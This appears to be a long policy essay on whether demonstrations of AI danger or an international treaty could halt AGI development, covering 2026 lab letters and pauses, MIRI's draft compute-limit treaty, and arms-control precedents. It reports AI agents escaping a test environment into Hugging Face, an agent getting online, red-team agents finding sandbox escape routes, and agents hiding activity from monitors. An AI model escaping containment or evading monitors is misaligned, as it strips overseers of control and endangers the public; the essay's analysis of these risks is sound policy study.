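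On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who soon numbered more than 1,200, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his co-founders among the signatories.

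They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The blogger thezvi strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and also read it as preparation for coordinating later.

The letter came soon after the Hugging Face break-in became public, but the incident may not have changed the signatories' minds. The passages quoted in the press are about the speed of automated research and the pressure of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling advances in capability, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also discussed the "need" to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better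 by breaking ranks. In terms of the sequence that Wentworth's question calls for, many people inside the laboratories would welcome a general slowdown but don't expect their rivals to join one. Signing the letter didn't reduce anyone's ability to build AGI.

OpenAI went further in August, pausing frontier training and shifting resources toward safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety rules. Later that month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several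 weeks.

OpenAI's August pause is the clearest case in 2026 of a demonstration changing a decision, because the people who made the decision cited the incident. But the company was training its most capable models again by September, when the agent got online and the company paused a second time.

During the second pause, which lasted 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its own research environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that gave its models limited access to the internet. The company repaired the faults, tightened its networks and resumed training on 1 October. It said it would keep its frontier models off the internet during training until it was satisfied with the safeguards. It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

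This was a responsible way to deal with a security failure, but it also shows why such incidents may not lead to a halt. OpenAI learned which faults to fix, and fixing them gave it a reason to continue. The company kept its chips, staff and knowledge, and its competitors did not have to wait. Christiano had also warned that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

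In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to a September report by the news agency ANI. Amodei was already persuaded, having signed the July letter, but the commitment was new. Evaluators inside a laboratory may spot a dangerous system earlier, but the laboratory can still build it. Of his proposals, only coordination and cooperation would slow anyone down, and those depend on people he doesn't control.

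### What governments did

Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The companies accepted some outside scrutiny, but the accord did not require any of them to give up chips, staff or research programmes.

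By then Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to talk about AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that the two countries' "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

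The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to use a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. The channel could be valuable if an incident like the Hugging Face break-in crossed a border. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory into a Chinese network, it would look like an American attack, and a prompt warning might prevent retaliation. But a country can warn another about its accidents while building AI as fast as it likes. Bessent said that competition would continue, and at the September meeting Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

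Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Trump opposed any global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. He did concede in his speech that AI had some bad elements, which people had to manage very carefully, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

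Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This promise covers how AI is used, so a country could keep it while building AGI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's description and the Chinese government news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of preventing security risks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports more pledges of cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

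A few days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Of all the measures that followed the summer's incidents, this one came closest to making AGI harder to build, but it applied only to a rival, which threatened countermeasures. It may also matter less over time. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy legally while it tried to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

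### The same danger as a reason to race

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used for cyberattacks. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can thus conclude that their own country needs more of it. This is a mild version of the reaction that critics of the near-takeover scenario predicted, and events much less serious than a near-takeover were enough to produce it.

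The incidents probably did not create this attitude, since Trump had often called for the United States to stay ahead of China before they happened. But they also failed to dislodge it, which counts against the view that demonstrations work by themselves.

One problem is that the incidents showed both the AIs' power and their owners' loss of control. An AI that can break into a well-defended network is alarming when it is loose, but it is also useful to an intelligence service. Officials who notice mainly the power will want the technology. Only those who conclude that its owner can't control it have a selfish reason to stop, and OpenAI's repairs suggested that owners can regain control fairly quickly.

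Wentworth's sceptical view therefore fits the events of 2026 fairly well. The incidents alarmed officials, and by November the presidents of the two leading AI powers were discussing how to keep the technology under human control. Gain-of-function research has not prompted as much, and this took only a few months. But Trump would rather lead in AI than have everyone stop, and the American restrictions give Xi little reason to expect restraint from the US. It is also unclear how much the incidents contributed to the discussions, because the presidents met several times in 2026 and had tariffs, chips and minerals to discuss anyway.

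### Staging a demonstration on purpose

The incidents are the best available test of what a deliberate demonstration could do, but they are a weak one because they were accidents. Nobody was using AI to persuade anyone, choosing the audience, or preparing an explanation.

A planned demonstration would have some advantages. The think tank's essay estimates that between 100 and 1,000 policymakers have most of the influence over AI policy worldwide, and that the majority have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. An organiser could show all of them the same experiment in a few months. The experiment could separate loss of control from raw power, for example by showing a system that pursues a goal its makers tried to train out of it. Sceptics could choose the conditions, which would make it harder to blame the result on a badly built test environment.

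A staged demonstration would also be less credible in one respect. OpenAI had good reason to be embarrassed by the break-in at Hugging Face, so few people would suspect it of inventing the story. If a company staged a frightening display, officials might suspect it of wanting publicity or rules that would burden its smaller competitors. A foreign government would be even more suspicious, because a persuasive display of danger is what a country would produce if it wanted its rival to stop.

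Each government could get around this by running the experiment on its own country's models. Chinese evaluators who watched a Chinese system defeat its safeguards would learn that the danger applied to them without having to trust any Americans. The planned exchange of testing methods between the United States and China could make this possible, although neither government has said it wants to use the exchange this way.

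Tentative estimates of the risk of an AI takeover by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give a rough idea of how much such a demonstration would have to achieve to be pivotal. In figures quoted in the think tank's essay, he put the risk at about 45% with roughly today's effort and about 7% with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. On these figures, a demonstration that raised the chance of such an agreement by ten percentage points would reduce the risk by 3.8 points, which is very worthwhile but much nearer to Arbital's 51% card than to its 90% card. To cut the risk by 20 points, it would have to raise the chance of an agreement by about 53 points. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller benefit from the agreement, so the required increase would be larger.

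The AI in a demonstration can be much weaker than one that could persuade any head of government, but it can't be entirely harmless, because it has to be capable of the behaviour the organisers want to show. A very weak system would be safe to show but easy to dismiss. The more convincing the system, the more the organisers depend on the kind of containment that failed in July, when models got out of a test environment that their makers thought would hold them and into Hugging Face.

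Organisers could repeat a demonstration with each new generation of models, which might counter the fading of effects seen in persuasion experiments. The essay's author thinks that a single meeting with an official achieves almost nothing and that people change their minds after hearing the same message from several independent sources. But if agents escape every few months and companies repair the damage each time without anything terrible happening, officials may come to regard escapes as a normal drawback of a useful technology.

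## A treaty that halts AI development: whether agreement leaves the capability intact

The governments that discussed AI in 2026 did not give up any chips, staff or research programmes. Yudkowsky argues that the acute risk period would not end even if the leaders of every country able to build AGI became convinced of the danger, agreed to stop and kept their word.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 list "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Each year, building AGI takes a smaller share of the world's computing power, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build it. If all the powerful actors held back together, he wrote, they would only delay the moment when somebody destroys the world, unless progress in computer hardware and software both stopped completely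 across the whole Earth.

The argument is a serious problem for persuasion because a campaign can win over only the people it reaches. At first it might need to persuade only a few governments and companies. Ten years later it might also need to persuade universities, criminal groups and hobbyists, and one refusal would be enough to break the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

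But besides refraining from AI development, governments that have changed their minds can lock up the chips, inspect the data centres and forbid the research. These measures would target the remaining capability directly and bring the world nearer to Yudkowsky's exception.

### What governments would take away

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, include the full text of an example treaty in their report. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, but they would stop development earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Members would limit how many operations (single steps of arithmetic) anyone can use to train a model.

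| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² operations in a training run | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Governments ban it |
| 10²⁴ operations in a training run | Governments ban it |
| 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one cluster | The owner must keep the chips in a monitored facility |

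Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Sixteen of them would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an unregistered cluster just under the limit could train small models but would need years to train a forbidden one. The ban would affect developers immediately, because DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

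Governments would look for the chips through sales records, satellite images, electricity use and informants, starting with the largest data centres because those are hardest to hide. Under the report's schedule, they would monitor every cluster of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, every cluster above 1,000 by the tenth day and every cluster above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest clusters would take two years. The treaty text gives governments only 120 days to find and consolidate them all, which looks optimistic by comparison.

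Owners could keep running existing AI models inside the monitored facilities. Inspectors would use cameras and power meters, and would rerun some of the declared work to check that the results matched. They could also insist on slow connections between chips, since training needs much faster links than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

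The treaty would need to limit research as well as computing. Members would forbid better training methods for general-purpose AI, techniques for spreading training across many small sites, and work on more efficient AI chips. Specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could continue. Policing research may be feasible because fairly few people are involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Governments would interview such people, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

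Countries that broke the rules, or that never signed and tried to build superintelligence, would face sanctions and then possibly sabotage of their computers, seizure of their chips or, as a last resort, military strikes. A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but during that time would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

Yudkowsky used "burn all the GPUs" as a placeholder for a pivotal act. Under this treaty, governments would instead count and guard the GPUs, and keep the option of destroying them.

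### Chips that still exist

Most of the physical capability would survive a treaty, though in guarded buildings. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. If AGI needed 10²⁶ operations, an illustrative figure, the same data centre could finish the training in about twelve days. A government that already knew what to build and expelled the inspectors would leave its rivals little time to respond.

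Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, and that others could easily intervene. They chose the more permissive version because it preserves the benefits of existing AI and is easier to sell politically. They also suggest stronger protections that they left out of the text, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's clusters, so that a government that changed its mind would no longer have working chips.

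The United States and China could also each block inspections on their own territory, because inspecting a suspicious site requires the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are those two countries. The other would have to rely on its intelligence services, and if it found good evidence, the treaty would permit it to act alone. But a military strike on an American or Chinese data centre might start a war between nuclear powers, despite both sides' promises not to treat such strikes as provocation. The threat of force is therefore more believable against smaller countries.

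The count would also miss some chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret site with 10,000 of those would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size, but are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, which would take a little over three years to do the same work.

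The agreement leaves the capability intact in one sense, since the chips would still run and the engineers would remember what they know. But a company that would otherwise need only money and a decision by its managers to build the AI would have to hide from several intelligence services, or a whole state would have to break openly with the others, and promises alone would not create these obstacles.

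### How long the margin lasts

The limit on training protects people only while AGI needs more computing than the limit allows. Suppose the limit sits 100 times below what AGI would need with today's methods. Nobody knows the real margin, and Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how large a training run would be dangerous, which is why they set the limit low. If better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor r each year, the margin lasts

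ln 100 / ln r years,

which is the number of times one has to divide 100 by r to get down to 1.

The margin lasts 4.2 years with r = 3, the rate Scher and colleagues take from a 2024 study of progress in language models. It lasts 2.6 years with r = 6, the rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). That paper combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then estimates how much capability extra computing adds by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta used the same recipe within a generation but different amounts of computing. The paper attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms and data.

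Their estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50. At 50 the margin would last about 14 months, and at 1 it would never shrink. When they included only the models that used their computing most efficiently, the central estimate rose to 9, at which the margin would last 2.1 years. The highest values come from the Llama 3.1 family, whose results Ho and colleagues trust less than the others.

Without limits on research, Yudkowsky's argument proves right fairly quickly. Sixteen H100s would need 200 years to perform the illustrative 10²⁶ operations. If the number of operations needed for AGI fell threefold every year, the same chips could perform them in two years after 4.2 years of this progress, and in a week after 8.4 years. By then, AGI would need no more computing than the treaty lets anyone use without approval.

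Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved, and the coalition's technical staff could do so immediately in an emergency, but an emergency change would expire after thirty days unless the American and Chinese governments both approved it. The limits could also only fall so far in practice. To keep up with a threefold yearly improvement, inspectors would have to shrink the largest permitted unmonitored cluster from sixteen chips to one in about two and a half years. The report's schedule for registering single chips is "Never". Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

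The treaty therefore depends heavily on its research ban. Ho and colleagues estimate that if developers held the computing used for training constant, better algorithms would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale. The leading models have been improving by 0.55 units a year from all causes, so a limit on computing alone might still allow progress at more than half that pace.

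A 100-fold margin would last twenty years only if the requirement fell by no more than a factor of about 1.26 a year. A research ban would have to slow algorithmic progress to about a fifth of its usual pace if that pace is threefold a year, or an eighth if it is sixfold. This seems possible, because the measured rates come from a period when thousands of well-paid people were trying to improve AI and could test ideas on enormous clusters. If governments took away the salaries, clusters and conferences, most researchers would probably find other work.

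A few people could still undo a good deal of this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size, which might come with little warning, would reduce a 100-fold margin to 14-fold, which would last 2.4 years at the threefold rate. Researchers could also succeed with a different approach to AI that needs far fewer chips, and a small group working on ordinary computers would be very hard to detect.

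### An agreement that can lapse

Governments can abandon an agreement long before the margin runs out. A simple model shows how much this matters. Each year, with invented probabilities, one of several things may happen:

- People find a way to build AGI safely, which ends the danger, with probability s = 0.05.
- Somebody builds a catastrophic AI. The probability is 0.30 without an agreement and h = 0.01 under one, since there might be a secret project.
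- The agreement lapses, with probability L, and the world returns to its earlier situation.

If none of these happens, the next year starts in the same way. Without an agreement, the chance of eventually reaching safety is

P0 = s / (s + 0.30) = 0.05 / 0.35 = 14%.

With an agreement, it is

P = (s + L × P0) / (s + L + h).

The numerator includes both ways to succeed: finding a safe method while the agreement holds, and finding one after it lapses.

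| Yearly chance of lapse (L) | Average life of the agreement if nothing else ends it | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent | 83% |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 66% |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 52% |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 40% |
| 0.30 | 3.3 years | 26% |

An agreement with L = 0.02 raises the odds by 52 percentage points, which is surely drastic enough for Arbital's card deck. With L = 0.30, it adds 12 points. The leaders might be equally sincere in both cases and sign the same text. The first agreement is pivotal because of what happens in the decades after the signing, so winning the signatures is only part of the persuader's job.

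A shrinking margin works like a lapse, even if every government keeps to the treaty. If the limit on training stops protecting people after about 4.2 years, L is roughly 0.24 and the chance of safety is 28%. If the research ban slows progress to a quarter of the threefold rate, the margin lasts nearly 17 years and the chance rises to 49%.

Secret projects matter too. With L = 0.02, raising h from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the chance of safety from 66% to 44%, so catching cheaters could matter as much as keeping the signatories together.

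The model favors agreements in at least one respect, because it assumes that a lapse returns the world to where it started. The treaty would let factories keep making AI chips, so a lapse might release more computing power than the world had at the signing. The executive council could reduce this danger by limiting yearly production. If the yearly chance of catastrophe after a lapse doubled to 0.60, the chance of safety with L = 0.30 would fall from 26% to 20%, which is still better than 14%.

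A halt might also slow the search for a safe method, since researchers could not train large new models to study. The treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but many alignment researchers want to work on the most capable systems. If the yearly chance of finding a safe method fell from 0.05 to 0.02 while the agreement held, then with L = 0.02 the chance of reaching safety would be 46% instead of 66%. Some people expect alignment to be much easier once researchers can see what AGI looks like. If they are right, researchers would spend many years studying the wrong systems if the halt started too early.

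If s = 0, then P0 and P are both zero for any L above zero. An agreement that lasts fifty years on average would then give people many more years of life, which is worth having, but without an exit it would not make a good long-run outcome any more likely.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts broadly agreed that the methods worked. Lifting them would also require strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the new systems. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. In the model, the chance of finding a safe method within five years is about 23%, and the average wait is twenty years. Yudkowsky's list gives another reason for patience. He wrote that the problem would still be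 extremely threatening if people had unlimited time but only one try at a dangerous AI, so even after a halt they would have to get the first try right.

Twenty years is a long time for any political commitment. The treaty has unlimited duration, but so did the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States left in 2019. Companies would lose business every year, the United States would give up its lead, and newly elected leaders would inherit rules they had never been persuaded to accept. If the halt succeeded, nothing terrible would happen, and people could take this as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated.

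Opponents could use AI to make that case. Developers have already released the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of many models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent people from using them. The treaty would ban extensive further training of these models but allow smaller amounts, so a company that wanted the halt to end could still fine-tune one into a persuasive chatbot.

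Governments could make the halt depend less on continued belief by making it slow to reverse. If a new president could restart AI development with one order, L would be at least the chance that voters elect a president who would give it. If the president first had to rebuild chip factories, allies, rivals or the next election could stop the project during the several years that would take. This is the best answer to the complaint that persuasion leaves everyone able to build AGI, because people need to stay persuaded only long enough to give up some of that ability.

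### Why MIRI turned to governments

MIRI spent years working on how to align a powerful AI, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that saving the world would take an AGI. Since 2023, MIRI has asked governments to stop anyone from building AGI. It says in its *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. This looks like a reversal, particularly since Yudkowsky had written that people can't just decide not to build AGI.

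In that same argument, Yudkowsky said that restraint would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere. The treaty is meant to stop both. It restricts research and better chips as well as large training runs, and it applies to countries that don't sign. A weaker agreement in which the leading companies promised to be careful would still fail by his 2022 standard.

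His claim that a pivotal act requires AI, because otherwise people could do it today, is harder to reconcile with the treaty. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, and no part of it requires an AGI. They write that the political will is missing. One can defend his claim by saying that a treaty nobody will sign is not something people can do today. But then the obstacle was always partly what people believed, and beliefs can change without an AGI.

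If nobody can align an AGI powerful enough for a pivotal act in time, a treaty becomes the better option even if its prospects are poor. Someone at MIRI explained in an online discussion that if AI were easy to direct at a concrete task such as building nanotechnology, their priority would be to use it to prevent others from destroying the world. They would not want to reduce that plan's chances at all to make the United States and the European Union more likely to agree to monitor large computing clusters. They would also be much less enthusiastic about government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time.

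The pessimism has to be about solving alignment in time, not about whether it can be solved at all. If alignment were impossible, s would be zero and a halt would not lead to a solution. Yudkowsky has said that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, regards alignment as a fairly normal scientific problem. He thinks people will fail because they need to master it before they have spent much time working with AGI, and hardly anyone is working on the hard parts. Someone who holds these views should want more time above all, and a treaty would provide it.

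People who are more hopeful about alignment have less to gain from a treaty, though they may still want one. If the yearly chance of catastrophe without an agreement were 0.05 instead of 0.30, the chance of reaching safety would already be 50%. An agreement with L = 0.02 would raise it to 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points, which is about half what it offers a pessimist.

MIRI's new strategy also depends on its judgement that governments are more likely to act than it once thought. That judgement doesn't follow from pessimism about alignment and could be wrong. The 2026 talks resemble the early stages of a gradual path that Scher and colleagues sketch, which begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels between the United States and China. Binding limits on training come only in the later stages, and neither government has proposed them.

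### What an AI would add

People have argued for a halt for years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses of the US Congress have asked the institute what legislation would help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished their treaty in the proceedings of an AI conference in July, and still wrote that the political will did not exist. Governments already have draft treaties they could sign, so an AI that drafted a better one would add little.

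An AI might help most by bringing the agreement forward. In the model, an agreement with L = 0.02 that starts now gives a 66% chance of reaching safety. If it starts a year later, there is a 5% chance that someone finds a safe method in the meantime, a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 65% chance that neither happens and the agreement can still be signed. The chance of reaching safety is then 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.66, or 48%. A second year of delay lowers it to 36%. An AI that brought the agreement forward from next year to now would therefore raise the chance of safety by 18 points. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 5%, the gain would be about 2.5 points.

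The AI could also help the agreement last. Inspectors will have to go through huge quantities of satellite images, sales records and declared computing jobs, and a fairly weak AI, even one that doesn't understand presidents, could help them find the suspicious cases. If this lowered h from 0.05 to 0.01, it would add 22 points in the model without changing anybody's mind. Better inspection might also make signing easier, since a leader who believes in the danger may refuse only because rivals could cheat.

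Waiting for a more persuasive AI would be a mistake, because algorithms would keep improving and chips would keep spreading. At the threefold rate, two years of waiting would reduce the original 100-fold margin to 11-fold, which would last only another 2.2 years. The systems that exist when the halt begins would also be more dangerous to run. The treaty mostly restricts training, because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They write that if someone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research before the halt begins, governments would also need to control how people use it, with more invasive inspections. An AI much better than people at winning over governments would probably be good at AI research too, so building one to obtain the treaty would probably make the treaty harder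 to enforce. Any AI that helps to argue for a halt should therefore probably be one that already exists.

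## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: agreements that left the capability in place

Governments have signed treaties promising not to build weapons they knew how to build. In one of their 2021 conversations, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how well such treaties have worked, and Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, joined in.

Ngo suggested that if someone in the 1930s had described the next 80 years of nuclear history to Yudkowsky, he would have called it "insanely optimistic". He would have predicted from trends in technology that, thirty years after the first bomb, people could build one in their back yards while governments failed to stop them. Ngo admitted that he could not have thought of a compelling reply in the 1930s. The best replies depended on details nobody yet knew, such as how uranium enrichment works. He expected the details of AGI to offer similar chances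 for control, and noted that limits on computing power had seemed much less promising before modern machine learning.

Yudkowsky replied that countries had also learned the details of biological weapons and written treaties about them, and that the treaties had failed. His source was Shulman, who explained that the great powers didn't care much about biological weapons, so they signed as a formality and left out verification. The nuclear and chemical treaties did include verification, which Shulman thought had worked. The AI version of the biological treaty would be "a nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles", after which everyone would build AGI dangerously without saying so. Yudkowsky found this incredibly plausible. The White House accord of September 2026, which no court can enforce, is already fairly close to such a statement.

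Yudkowsky conceded that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. Before 1946 the great powers fought the largest wars they could sustain, and then they stopped. But he pointed out that nobody has an incentive to start a global nuclear war. He also said he was more optimistic than most people about global warming and considered no other trend nearly as unmanageable as AGI, so his pessimism is about AGI, not governments in general.

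### Biological weapons: a promise without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade only their use, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by UNODA, the United Nations office for disarmament. The convention has no end date and is one of the most widely joined treaties in history. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, counts 190 countries that have ratified it and only five that have not signed it.

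American leaders changed their minds about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the country's offensive programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Because it had nuclear weapons, it had little use for biological ones and gave up little by destroying them.

Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded their programme. About two years after signing, they founded Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention provided no inspectors to check their account. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected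 to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, though Shulman says that Russia under Putin denies it ever existed.

Pasechnik's defection supports the plan in MIRI's draft AI treaty to offer whistleblowers asylum, but he came forward fifteen years after Biopreparat began. A secret AI project might need far less time and far fewer people.

The Biological Weapons Convention left most of the capability in place even for honest members. It allows defensive research, which Shulman considers basically as bad as offensive research. Members agreed to declare their past programmes and vaccine factories to one another, but the vast majority have consistently failed to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

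Attempts to add inspections have failed too. Government experts considered 21 possible measures in the early 1990s, and negotiators worked on a binding protocol from January 1995 to July 2001. UNODA records that they never finished the protocol. They still disagreed about export controls and how freely inspectors could visit sites. In 2022 the members set up another working group that may discuss verification, though Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress unlikely.

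Without inspections, accusations of cheating come mostly from intelligence services. In a report covering 2002 and 2003, the US State Department accused China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria of possessing or pursuing biological weapons. That was more countries than it accused under any other treaty, according to the Arms Control Association. The department says that China continued offensive biological weapons work until 1987, three years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention (The Washington Times, 2022). In 2025 it said that North Korea had a dedicated national programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

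The promise may still have done some good. But NTI says that, in one group of countries with past programmes, most had abandoned them by the time they signed, which suggests that the treaty largely recorded decisions governments had already made. It did little to bind the Soviet Union, which had decided not to abandon its programme.

### Chemical weapons: inspectors and declared stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, required members to destroy their stocks. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants. The largest owners, the United States and the Soviet Union, had begun to change their minds by 1990, when they agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks.

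By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last chemical munitions, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had eliminated all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. China declared only a small programme, which it has since dismantled, yet the OPCW had carried out more than 500 inspections to verify this by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

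Any country with a chemical industry could make chemical weapons again. The factories stay open and inspectors check what they produce, much as an AI treaty would let data centres run under supervision. This is the best precedent for the view that governments can police a capability without removing it.

Syria is the clearest failure. In 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its leaders wanted to avoid a bombing and had not changed their minds about the weapons. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens more people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. The inspectors had dealt with what Syria declared, but Syria had not declared everything.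 Smuggled AI chips would create the same gap in an AI agreement, because inspectors would not know about them.

In April 2022 the US government also said that Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria had all failed to uphold their commitments (Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack on a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, but Russia denies responsibility. The convention has greatly reduced stocks of chemical weapons but has not ended their use.

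### Nuclear weapons: nine owners instead of twenty-five

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. Together they held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Its five recognised nuclear-armed members, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, agree to work toward disarmament. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

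South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its leaders changed their minds after their situation changed, as Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and the government was preparing to end apartheid. The country kept the enriched uranium. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory in the 1990s. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter jacob listed South Africa's decision among successful policies on extreme risks, but qualified the NPT with "sort of" because its effect is unclear.

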